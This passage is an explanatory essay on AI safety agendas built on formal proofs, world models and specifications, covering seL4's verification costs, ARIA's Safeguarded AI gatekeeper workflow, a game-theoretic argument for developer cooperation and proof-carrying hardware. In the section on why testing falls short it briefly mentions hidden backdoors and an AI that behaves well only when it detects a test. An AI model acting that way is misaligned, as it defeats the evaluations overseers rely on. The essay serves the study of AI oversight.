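# Safety agendas that rely on AI to make formal world models and specifications cheap

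## What a formal safety guarantee consists of and what it costs

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system stays within certain limits, provided its surroundings behave as a certain model describes. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for a few programs, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler. They used formal verification, which means giving a machine-checked proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement.

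In the 2020s several AI safety researchers proposed extending the method to advanced AI, including AI that acts in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) named one family of these proposals "guaranteed safe AI", and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme. All of the proposals require mathematics that has taken specialists years to write, even for programs of a few thousand lines. They therefore depend on AI soon doing most of this writing cheaply. How likely that is depends on what the work consists of, because AI could cut the cost of one part a hundredfold and leave the cost of the rest about the same.

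### A tank, a valve and a storm

Suppose a storm-water tank is 10 m deep. Water flows in through a valve, and the level rises by at most 1 m a minute while the valve is open. A controller orders the valve to close when the level reaches 8 m, and the valve then takes up to 1.5 minutes to shut. Can the tank overflow?

A safety proof requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment a system acts in, including what is uncertain about it. In this model, the water level h, in metres, starts below 8, rises by no more than 1 m a minute until the valve has shut, and does not rise after that. The valve shuts within 1.5 minutes of the order. These limits on rate and time express the uncertainty. The modeller needs to know a rate that the water never exceeds, but not how fast it will rise on a given day.

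A formal guarantee also requires a specification, a precise mathematical statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For the tank, one line is enough: h ≤ 10 at all times.

The proof is short. Until the controller signals the valve to close, h is at most 8. While the valve is closing, the level rises by at most 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 m, so h is at most 9.5. Once the valve has shut, the level stops rising. Therefore h never exceeds 9.5, which is less than 10.

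Someone who writes those steps out in a formal language has a proof certificate: a record of why a claim holds, which a small program can check without trusting whoever produced it. That small program is the proof checker. It knows the rules of logic and arithmetic, goes through the certificate line by line, and accepts or rejects it. An engineer, an AI system or a lucky monkey could have written the certificate, and the check would be equally good. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, builds its case for AI-written proofs on this point: an untrusted AI can do the searching, because a compact checker inspects whatever it finds. (Guaranteed safe AI has a wider term, the verifier, for the part of the system that establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. For the tank, the verifier would be the program that finds the certificate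 together with the one that checks it.)

Suppose a storm makes the water rise at 1.5 m a minute. If the valve takes its full 1.5 minutes, the level climbs 2.25 m, from 8 m to 10.25 m, and the tank overflows. Any rate above 1.33 m a minute would also cause an overflow. The proof is still valid, and a checker would accept it again, because the theorem covers only tanks in which the water rises by at most 1 m a minute.

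Validation is checking whether a world model matches reality and whether a specification captures what people meant, and no proof can settle either question. For the tank, validating the model would mean studying rainfall records and timing the valve when there is grit in it. The specification can be wrong even if the model is accurate. Suppose the closed valve sends water back up the pipe and into a street. The tank level stays at 9.5 m, so the specification is met, but basements flood because the specification doesn't cover them.

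Engineers can guard against a bad model by making pessimistic assumptions. If they assume a rise of up to r metres a minute, the valve has to start closing at 10 − 1.5r metres or lower. For r = 1.5 that is 7.75 m, which sacrifices little capacity. For r = 4 it is 4 m, and more than half the tank stands empty on most days. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this sort of caution, saying that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate it. Caution makes a guarantee more likely to hold in reality, but it also makes the system less useful, and somebody still has to choose r.

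### What seL4 cost

Even the tank example involves all five kinds of work. People have to model the environment, specify what is acceptable, prove that the system complies, and validate the model and the specification. They also have to keep all of these up to date, because the town might pave over a field upstream next year and make the water come faster. The proof in this example took four sentences, but the rainfall study might take a season.

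In the best-documented software project the proportions run the other way. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. A team in Australia proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes, using a proof assistant (a program in which people construct proofs that the machine then checks). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, broke down the effort, and a later paper with the same lead author, Klein and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the items into one account:

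| Item | Person-years | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 2 | building the kernel |
| C code | 0.2 | building the kernel |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 | specifying |
| Executable specification, a more detailed layer derived from the prototype | 0.2 | specifying |
| Language frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 | proving, with some modelling |
| Proof that the executable specification matches the abstract one | 8 | proving |
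| Proof that the C code matches the executable specification | 3 | proving |
| Total | 22.7 | |

Writing the specifications took half a person-year, about 2 per cent of the total effort. The proof and its tools took 20 person-years, or 88 per cent. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that automating proof would solve nearly the whole problem.

The table somewhat understates the effort that went into the specifications, because it counts much of their debugging as proof. The proof that linked the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one, and Klein and colleagues trace roughly half of these to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Four-fifths of the effort in that step went into more than 150 invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every kernel operation (for instance, that every reference the kernel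 might use leads to an object of the right type). Working out which invariants are true is partly proving and partly deciding what to claim, and the accounts do not separate the two.

The 9 person-years spent on tools also include modelling. The environment of a C program is a machine that executes C, so the team had to define precisely what each construct of the language does before it could prove anything about the kernel. It is unclear how much of that time this took.

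The table has no row for validation. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Klein and colleagues also raise the cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They concede the point, but reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it faster. That is a fair reply for a kernel, but it depends on how easily people can read the specification, and it would weaken if the specification ran to a hundred thousand lines.

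seL4 has its own version of the storm. After 2009 the team proved a confidentiality theorem, according to which one partition of the system cannot learn another's secrets. The formal models behind the theorem contain no notion of time. A program that learns something by measuring how long an operation takes therefore falls outside the theorem, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* acknowledges that seL4 has known covert channels that the theorem does not cover.

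With more proof work, a team can sometimes prove what it previously assumed. The seL4 team first assumed that the compiler was correct, then spent about 2 more person-years proving that the binary code matches the C code. This works because a compiler's output is itself a mathematical object, so it wouldn't work for an assumption about rainfall.

The effort needed to maintain the proofs depended less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it disturbed. One new system call, which bundled a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to re-verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. The change that took the most proof effort for its size was a new kind of access right that the kernel creates on the fly. It touched less than 5 per cent of the code but broke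 several properties that had already been proved, and re-verifying it took about one person-year, 17 per cent of the original proof effort. The proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to about 500,000 by 2015, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel.

ARIA gives a different total, about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme, repeats it in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) and adds that nobody will harden a power grid at that pace. Neither text explains the number, but it may be a sum of figures in the 2014 account: 20.5 person-years for the correctness proof with its specifications and tools, 0.4 for verifying an optimised message path, 4.1 for the security proofs and 2 for the binary code, which total 27.0. If so, ARIA's figure includes proofs that did not exist in 2009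 and leaves out the 2.2 person-years spent building the kernel. The 9,300 lines are 8,700 lines of C plus 600 of assembly, of which the 2009 proof covered 7,500. Trustworthy Systems gives another total, about 25 person-years for design, code and proof together. The totals are of the same order of magnitude and differ mostly because they cover different work.

A standard estimating tool gives 4 person-years for building the seL4 kernel conventionally, without any proof, so the verified kernel took between five and six times as much effort. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* calculates its cost at $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of a common security standard. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 8 person-years, 6 of them for proof, because the tools now existed.

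CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it generates does only what the source program permits. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, put the proof at 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. In an earlier, smaller version, about three-quarters of the lines were correctness proof and a tenth defined the programming languages involved, so proof was again the largest part, at least by line count. The guarantee has a similar gap. If the source program writes past the end of an array, the C standard leaves the result undefined, and the theorem then places no limit on what the compiled program does.

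### How much cheaper proof would save

Suppose that proof makes up a share p of the cost of a guarantee, and that AI makes proof s times cheaper and nothing else. If the old cost was 1, the new cost is 1 − p for everything other than proof, plus p/s for the proof. The guarantee as a whole becomes cheaper by the factor

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If proof takes up a share p of the total effort and AI cuts the effort of proof by a factor of s, the total falls to (1 − p) + p/s of what it was. This is Amdahl's law, which programmers use to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it speeds up. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the total falls to 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, about a ninefold reduction. With p = 0.5, the reduction is about twofold. At that point the reduction depends almost entirely on p, because even if proof took no effort at all, the two reductions would be tenfold and twofold.

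For seL4, p depends on what AI is assumed to replace. If it replaces all the proof work and the tool-building behind it, p is 0.88 and the saving at s = 100 is almost eightfold. In the team's forecast for a second kernel, with the tools already built, p is 6/8 and the saving is just under fourfold. If AI could do the kernel-specific proofs but people still had to build the frameworks, p would be 0.48 and the saving slightly less than twofold. The first case seems closest to what the advocates have in mind, and its saving is large, so the bet looks good for software on the seL4 numbers.

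The formula treats the five costs as independent, but in seL4 they were not, because failed proof attempts exposed hundreds of faults in the specifications. An AI that attempts proofs overnight might therefore make specification cheaper too, by finding false claims. Maintenance should benefit most, because so much of it consists of redoing proofs. But once proof is cheap, people will also want guarantees for systems that nobody would have tried to verify before, and p may be smaller for those systems.

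### Does this carry over to the physical world?

Guaranteed safe AI is meant to cover cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, such as a power grid. The cost figures for these systems are quite different. The nearest established practice is model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the effects of possible actions and picks the best one. Gevers wrote in *Modelling and identification* that after some 40 years of progress, modelling a process and fitting the model to data was still the major cost of any advanced control project. For heating and cooling buildings, *Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation and Model Predictive Control for Buildings* (2022) cites an estimate that this work takes up to 70 per cent of the total effort.

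Those projects did not prove any safety properties, so the 70 per cent does not translate directly into a value of p. For proof to make up 90 per cent of the total cost, it must cost nine times as much as everything else combined. In seL4 it cost more than seven times as much, partly because everything else cost so little. The designers decided what the kernel should do, so they could write it down in four months. In a control project, everything else includes building a model from measurements. If adding a proof only doubled the total cost, p would be 0.5, and even free proofs would save no more than half.

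A model that is good enough for control may be unfit for a guarantee. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports on two controllers for the heat pump of a 1920s house in Indiana. One of them updated its thermal model from new data every day for a month. During that month, its estimate of how much sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, so in the model, sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved a good deal of energy. But even a valid safety proof relative to this model would not have guaranteed the safety of the real house, because the model had the effect of sunshine backwards.

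One argument for a higher p is that physical systems are uncertain in ways that a kernel is not, and reasoning about uncertainty is hard. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, calls mismatches between model and process inevitable. In theory, controllers can track how uncertainty spreads through a forecast, but the review describes the computation as intractable in practice, and engineers instead use simplified assumptions or conservative safety margins, like starting to close the valve at 4 m. Better automated reasoning could replace some of those margins with proofs, which would make proof a significant part of the cost. The proofs would still need bounds on the uncertainty, and those have to come from measurement.

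So the seL4 figures support the bet for software and tell us rather little about tanks, grids or anything with people in it. For those, cheap proof is only one of several things that have to come true. The bet comes apart into five premises:

1. AI makes proofs cheap. For seL4 this means the 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof and, if possible, the 9 of tools. ARIA already points to off-the-shelf models that write verified code for many benchmark tasks.

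2. AI makes specifications cheap. Much of the hope here lies in autoformalisation, the translation by AI of ordinary language or informal mathematics into a formal language. The kernel's designers knew what they wanted. "Do not harm anyone" is another matter, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general.

3. AI makes world models cheap. Engineers have written adequate models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that handwork can be accurate enough, which leaves models that AI writes or learns from data.

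4. People can validate the results. A proof checker is no help with this. Suppose that modelling, specifying, proving and maintaining all became a hundred times cheaper, and that validation was a tenth of the original cost and stayed as it was. The saving would again be about ninefold, and validation would make up more than 90 per cent of what remained to be paid. Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

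5. All this comes in time, which means before people hand consequential decisions to AI systems that would need such a guarantee. Validation is the likeliest cause of delay, since it can involve waiting for the world to supply evidence, and a season of rainfall takes a season to record.

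## Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's original plan

Two documents from 2024 set out the bet most fully. In February, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published a thesis for Safeguarded AI, the programme he was then directing at ARIA. In May, he and Joar Skalse of Oxford University led the writing of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with 15 other authors including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper describes a family of possible designs. In the thesis, Dalrymple picks one of them and explains how to build it and why competing AI developers might agree to use it.

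### Why testing was not enough

Developers mostly rely on testing to decide whether a model is safe to release. In an evaluation, they put a fixed set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often it misbehaves. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple objects in ARIA's thesis that an evaluation can prove there is a problem by turning up a dangerous answer, but a clean result is little evidence of how the model would answer questions nobody asked. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, and no test set covers all the programs people might write. Red-teamers can be more inventive than the writers of a fixed list of questions, but there are few of them and they cannot try everything either.

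The framework paper adds three cases in which testing can miss a problem. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A saboteur could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An AI system that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

Testing can show that a risk is very small, but only if the trials resemble the conditions of real use. Under those conditions, 30,000 independent trials without harm give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. That record stops being a good guide if other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

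Dalrymple wanted a statement of a different form: for every starting condition C in an infinite family I, the probability that the system does something unsafe is at most p. The tank proof already had this form, since it covered every inflow rate up to 1 m a minute, and no finite series of tests could do that. But the storm was outside the family, and conditions that the modellers leave out are as unexamined as questions that evaluators never ask. Unlike tests, the proof covers every condition in the family, and it provides a written description of the family's limits that outsiders can criticise.

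### Three components, graded by strength

The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system mathematically. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an overflow. A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

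The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. Suppose the valve sticks somewhere between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 closings, and nobody knows where in that range. The model then includes a distribution for every rate in the range, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

For each component, the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would give if they worked, regardless of how hard they are to achieve.

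| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
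| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
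| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | The same, looking first where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On these scales, the tank has roughly a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. seL4's proof, which is far too long to read, is at level 9. According to the paper, level 9 is good enough for formal proofs, because people who understand a checker of a few hundred lines don't need to read the proof. The paper calls for level 8 or higher wherever a strong guarantee is required. In a revision of its thesis, ARIA also accepted level 7, because it was uncertain whether AI would find the proofs. This is a real concession, because a level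 7 estimate becomes correct with unlimited computing time, but after any finite time nobody knows how far off it is.

Where the world is too complex for engineers to model by hand, the paper suggests using AI to build the formal model. Language models could write probabilistic programs, which contain random choices, so that each run produces one possible future. These programs reach level 3 if experts audit them in full. Alternatively, neural networks could learn a distribution over theories from data, which reaches level 2. Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation.

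People are the hardest thing to model, and the paper describes it as dubious that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. The paper proposes listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is the same method as assuming a pessimistic inflow rate, but human behaviour varies much more widely than rainfall. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asked how anyone would build such a cautious model of human psychology, and how a specification could stop an AI from exploiting it.

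The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing to the scenarios people worry about. These involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Even if this argument holds, it shows only that a machine could have such a model, while Level 3 also requires that experts can read it.

Level 5 specifications rely on AI most directly, since AI writes their parts and people audit them. Level 3 and 6 specifications are written by hand and differ in scope. According to the paper, AI would help even with these, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. Finding such cases may be the most useful, because someone who can't judge a thousand lines of logic can often tell which of two outcomes is worse.

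For the verifier, AI would search for the proofs. The paper sketches a way to train it in which language models would translate the mathematical literature into formal statements and a prover would try to prove them. Each proof that passes the checker would become training data. A translation would count as correct if the prover can prove it and it helps prove other results in the way the original did. The paper describes this training as fairly safe, because an AI that sees only mathematics and computer science learns little about the outside world.

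The bet therefore best fits level 3 for the world model, level 5 for the specification and level 9 for the verifier. AI does the drafting in all three. People have to check everything except the proofs, which a small program can check.

How much they would have to check varies a great deal among the paper's examples. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program is equivalent to the old one and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability, which a specialist could start formalising today. Two other specifications are still written in English. The one for a household robot includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, and the one for an AI that designs climate interventions is that the climate is stable and the ecosystem healthy.

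### From the Open Agency Architecture to the gatekeeper

Much of the design predates both documents. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He credits the idea to Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler argues against merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process for tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug.

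Dalrymple's aim was to end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which one badly built AI could still cause a global catastrophe. He rested the plan on four hypotheses:

1. AI can learn a world model that covers enough of reality, accurately enough, to plan a way out of the acute risk period, and people can understand that model as well as they understand existing science.
2. There is a set of measurable features, intelligible to people, such that keeping all of them near zero makes humanity's survival very likely. Keeping them there is also feasible.
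3. A formally verified checker can establish bounds on what a trained AI system will do. It uses other AI only to speed up the search, so a bad suggestion costs time and cannot make a false result pass. All this becomes possible soon enough for developers to switch to it.
4. Designers can limit the system's planning to a fixed period, perhaps some decades, so that it does not lock the world into a permanent state.

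If any of these hypotheses failed, davidad expected the failure to show before deployment and make the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right for the third hypothesis, because the system won't be deployed if nobody finds a proof. It is less convincing for the first two. A world model can leave out something important and still look complete to everyone who audits it, and the checker will then accept proofs about an inaccurate model.

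The architecture had AI "modellers" to draft the world model, "elicitors" to help people express what they wanted in formal terms, a record of every change, and a final review by the people affected. ARIA's thesis turned these parts into a workflow around a gatekeeper, an AI-built safeguard that lets an AI system act only if its safety has been proved. It runs as follows:

1. Engineers take a frontier AI model and make several copies.
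2. They adapt some copies to draft formal text. One discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns the results into changes to the specification. Others talk to scientists or read papers and data, and propose changes to the world model. The thesis limits these copies to roughly human-level ability.
3. A version-control system, like those programmers use, records each proposed change. People audit every one.
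4. Engineers train another copy to do the actual task, by a form of reinforcement learning that favours systems whose behaviour is easy to verify. This copy may be far more capable than any human.
5. An AI searches for a certificate that the trained system meets the specification in every condition the world model allows.
6. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. With a rejection comes an error message or a counterexample, which the engineers can feed back into training.
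7. The operator deploys the system only if the checker has accepted the certificate.

The sixth step takes little computation because some certificates are easy to check even though they are hard to find. The thesis mentions one such kind, the barrier certificate, and a simple one works for the tank. It uses the sum h + τ, where τ is the number of minutes until the valve has shut. When the controller orders the valve to close, h is at most 8 and τ is at most 1.5, so the sum is at most 9.5. After that, h rises by at most 1 a minute while τ falls by 1 a minute, so the sum cannot grow, and h is at most 9.5 when τ reaches zero. Somebody had to think of using h + τ, but the checker only has to confirm that the sum starts at no more than 9.5 and never increases. For a neural network that controls a power grid, the corresponding formula may be enormous, and the plan relies on AI to find it.

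If no certificate covers the whole system, the thesis allows actions to be checked at run time instead. Before each action, a fast verifier has to show that a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If that check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous check established that it could recover. This guarantee, too, is relative to the world model, so the thesis also calls for software that compares incoming data with the model and raises an alarm when they diverge.

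The third step has no such shortcut. In the discussion of davidad's 2022 post, one objection was that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replied that the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact, that AI assistants could help if people used them with care, and that Google's codebase has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. Code review is a reasonable precedent for the amount of reading, but Google's programmers also run their code, and users complain when it breaks. A specification meant to prevent rare disasters gets hardly any such feedback.

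### A bound of 1 in 10,000

The thesis gives one example of a specification for an AI controller:

E_{ω∼Ω} ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one way that everything uncertain, such as the weather or when a pump fails, might turn out. The world model has an empty slot, S, for whatever is in control. For each ω, the model simulates events twice, first with the AI controller in the slot and then with something that does nothing. The statement inside the large brackets is true if some person v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. E averages over all ω, counting true as 1 and false as 0, which gives the probability that the statement is true. The specification requires this probability to be below 1 in 10,000.

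In words: it must be very unlikely that anyone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 equally likely storms, 50 would drown somebody if the tank's controller did nothing, and only 12 would with the controller running. If everyone who drowns in those 12 storms would have drowned anyway, the probability in the formula is zero and the controller passes. If each of the 12 storms drowns somebody who would otherwise have lived, the probability is 1.2 in 10,000 and the controller fails, even though far fewer storms are deadly. The formula limits the harm that the AI causes and does not offset this with the harm it prevents. It also counts a storm once whether one person drowns or a thousand.

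A controller that does nothing passes automatically, because the two runs are identical. The plan therefore needs a separate specification of success at the task, which the thesis also assigns to the drafting models. The plan must also define "doing nothing". If an AI has replaced the engineers who ran a power grid, doing nothing could mean a blackout, and almost any controller would look harmless by comparison.

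The formula fits on two lines because "Harmed" and "WorldModel" stand for definitions that nobody has written yet. In the revised thesis, ARIA instead used the example "Injured", which is narrower and probably easier to define.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to the framework paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year, so for this rule to guarantee a risk from model error below 1 in 10,000 over a year, ε must be under about 2 in 10 billion. Rainfall records cannot establish an error rate that low. Modellers can do better with pessimistic margins like the tank's, which make many errors harmless.

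### What each strand was to prove

ARIA backed the plan with £59 million over four years, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The thesis divides the work into three strands, each meant to address a claim that a sceptic might make.

| Strand | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration | Work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model and specify, say, a power grid or an epidemic | Draft models and specifications under expert supervision; submit proofs to the checker and revise them until they pass |
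| Machine learning | Even with a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be competitive | A learned controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Extract quantities from spreadsheets, drawings and charts; turn papers and data into models; search for certificates; learn controllers that can pass |
| Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses one in production | Run a real system, or advise its operators, better than existing methods do |

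People were to build most of the tooling themselves. They had to design a language general enough for differential equations, epidemics and neural networks, and then build the software around it. AI would write the descriptions of what the world contains, with experts supervising. Dalrymple took this approach from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that designers should therefore build in only methods for capturing it.

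The plan therefore depended mostly on the machine learning strand, which was supposed to make models, specifications and proofs easy to produce. The strand's planned demonstration was to run in a simulation, which a world model can match exactly. A controller that succeeded there would show that the training and the proofs work, but not whether people can validate a model of a real grid.

That test fell to the applications strand, whose first teams were to draft models and specifications by hand, in fields that scientists already understand well. Critics wanted to see something sooner. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had explained the earlier architecture in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), and a review posted there about two years later named the complete lack of prototypes as its main reason for not recommending such agendas to policymakers. (ARIA has since moved the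 money for machine learning into tooling.)

### Why rival developers might agree

A safe method of building AI helps little if the fastest developers ignore it. The thesis has an argument for why they might not, with four premises:

1. Researchers can find a way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
2. Such systems can eventually defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.
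3. This takes less than 15 years, after which developers can safely use superhuman AI without the restrictions.
4. In the meantime the verified systems yield more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI could.

The thesis concludes that if experts around the world came to believe all four, agreeing to the restrictions would become a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by breaking the agreement alone.

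Appendix B of the thesis supports this with a game between two developers, who each choose either the verified route or mainstream AI. If there is an accident, both get 0. If mainstream AI wins the race without an accident, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1. Mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of ending in an accident, compared with 0.6 per cent for the verified route. A developer on the verified route has a 5 per cent chance of beating a mainstream one. If the verified route wins, both sides share the benefits almost equally.

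The verified route also costs something, because for T years it yields only a fraction α₀ of the full value. With future income discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, so that γ = 1/1.0533, the share of the total value that survives is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

For T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9 per cent, which is where the thesis expects a successful programme to end up, α is about 0.66. The expected payoffs to a developer are then:

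| | Rival takes the verified route | Rival uses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the verified route | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer uses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer that breaks the agreement while its rival keeps it gets 0.51. It wins with probability 0.95 and avoids an accident with probability 0.5, which gives 0.475, and the chance that the verified side wins adds another 0.03. If both keep the agreement, each gets 0.66, so neither does better by breaking it. But if the rival is already racing, a developer gets 0.28 by racing and 0.08 by keeping the agreement, so it does better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both cooperation and racing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

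With these payoffs, a developer should cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is at least 57 per cent. The thesis also gives the estimates that people would hopefully hold after a successful programme, 13 years and 6 per cent. These are less favourable to cooperation, because the same calculation then requires a probability of at least 87 per cent.

The model depends much more on time than on income, so the premise about speed matters most. With the other numbers fixed, the agreement is stable as long as α is at least about 0.51. That allows 13 years if the verified systems earn nothing in the meantime, 14 if they earn 5 per cent, and between 18 and 19 if they earn 20 per cent. At the thesis's thresholds of 15 years and 5 per cent, α is 0.49, which makes it slightly better to break the agreement than to keep it. How long the route takes depends on how soon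 AI can do the formal work and people can validate it.

The argument depends even more on the 50 per cent chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose this number as the least confident assumption between two outcomes, rather than estimating it from evidence. With a ten-year route and the payoffs above, the agreement holds only if developers put the chance at 34 per cent or more. A developer who thinks it is 10 per cent would break the agreement unless the verified route took only about two years. The thesis examines how the result changes with this probability, but at a discount rate of 1 per cent, which suits patient players. At that rate, a 9 per cent chance of an accident is enough to sustain the agreement. The argument therefore depends largely on how dangerous developers believe their own products to be and how patient they are, and better proofs would not change either.

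The game has only two players, and an agreement among five or ten is harder to keep. It also assumes that each side can see what the other has chosen. Dalrymple hoped that certificates would help, since rivals who distrust each other could check each other's proofs. The framework paper compares this to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible. In 2026, ARIA judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Even with a consensus, a certificate shows only that one particular system meets its specification, so its owner could still be running a second, uncertified system in another building. Inspectors would need some control over the chips to rule that out.

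## Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, the founder of Beneficial AI Research, had already proposed building that control into the chips. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a world in which powerful hardware runs only programs that come with a proof of their safety. Both men later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and their proposal belongs to the same family of approaches. But Dalrymple mainly wanted to get useful work out of an AI system whose operators are trying to keep it safe, while Tegmark and Omohundro assume that someone is running a hostile one.

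### Programs that bring their own proof

The basic component dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had an operating-system kernel publish a safety policy. Anyone who wanted the kernel to run a program attached a formal proof that the program obeyed the policy, and the kernel checked the proof. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. According to Appel and Felten (2001), the first policy only limited which memory addresses a program could read, write and execute.

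Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs too complex for people, which would allow much richer policies. They also want to build the checks into hardware. One example of their "provably compliant hardware" is a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that executes only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks that a formal rule is met before a machine acts, for instance before a drone takes off. Other contracts govern who may change the rules, perhaps by a defined vote.

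Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their proposal with an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design software would not produce a dangerous virus, the GPUs would not run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not start and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to defeat all these barriers. Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks, starting with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then GPUs and the factories that make them.

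### Taking the skill out of the network

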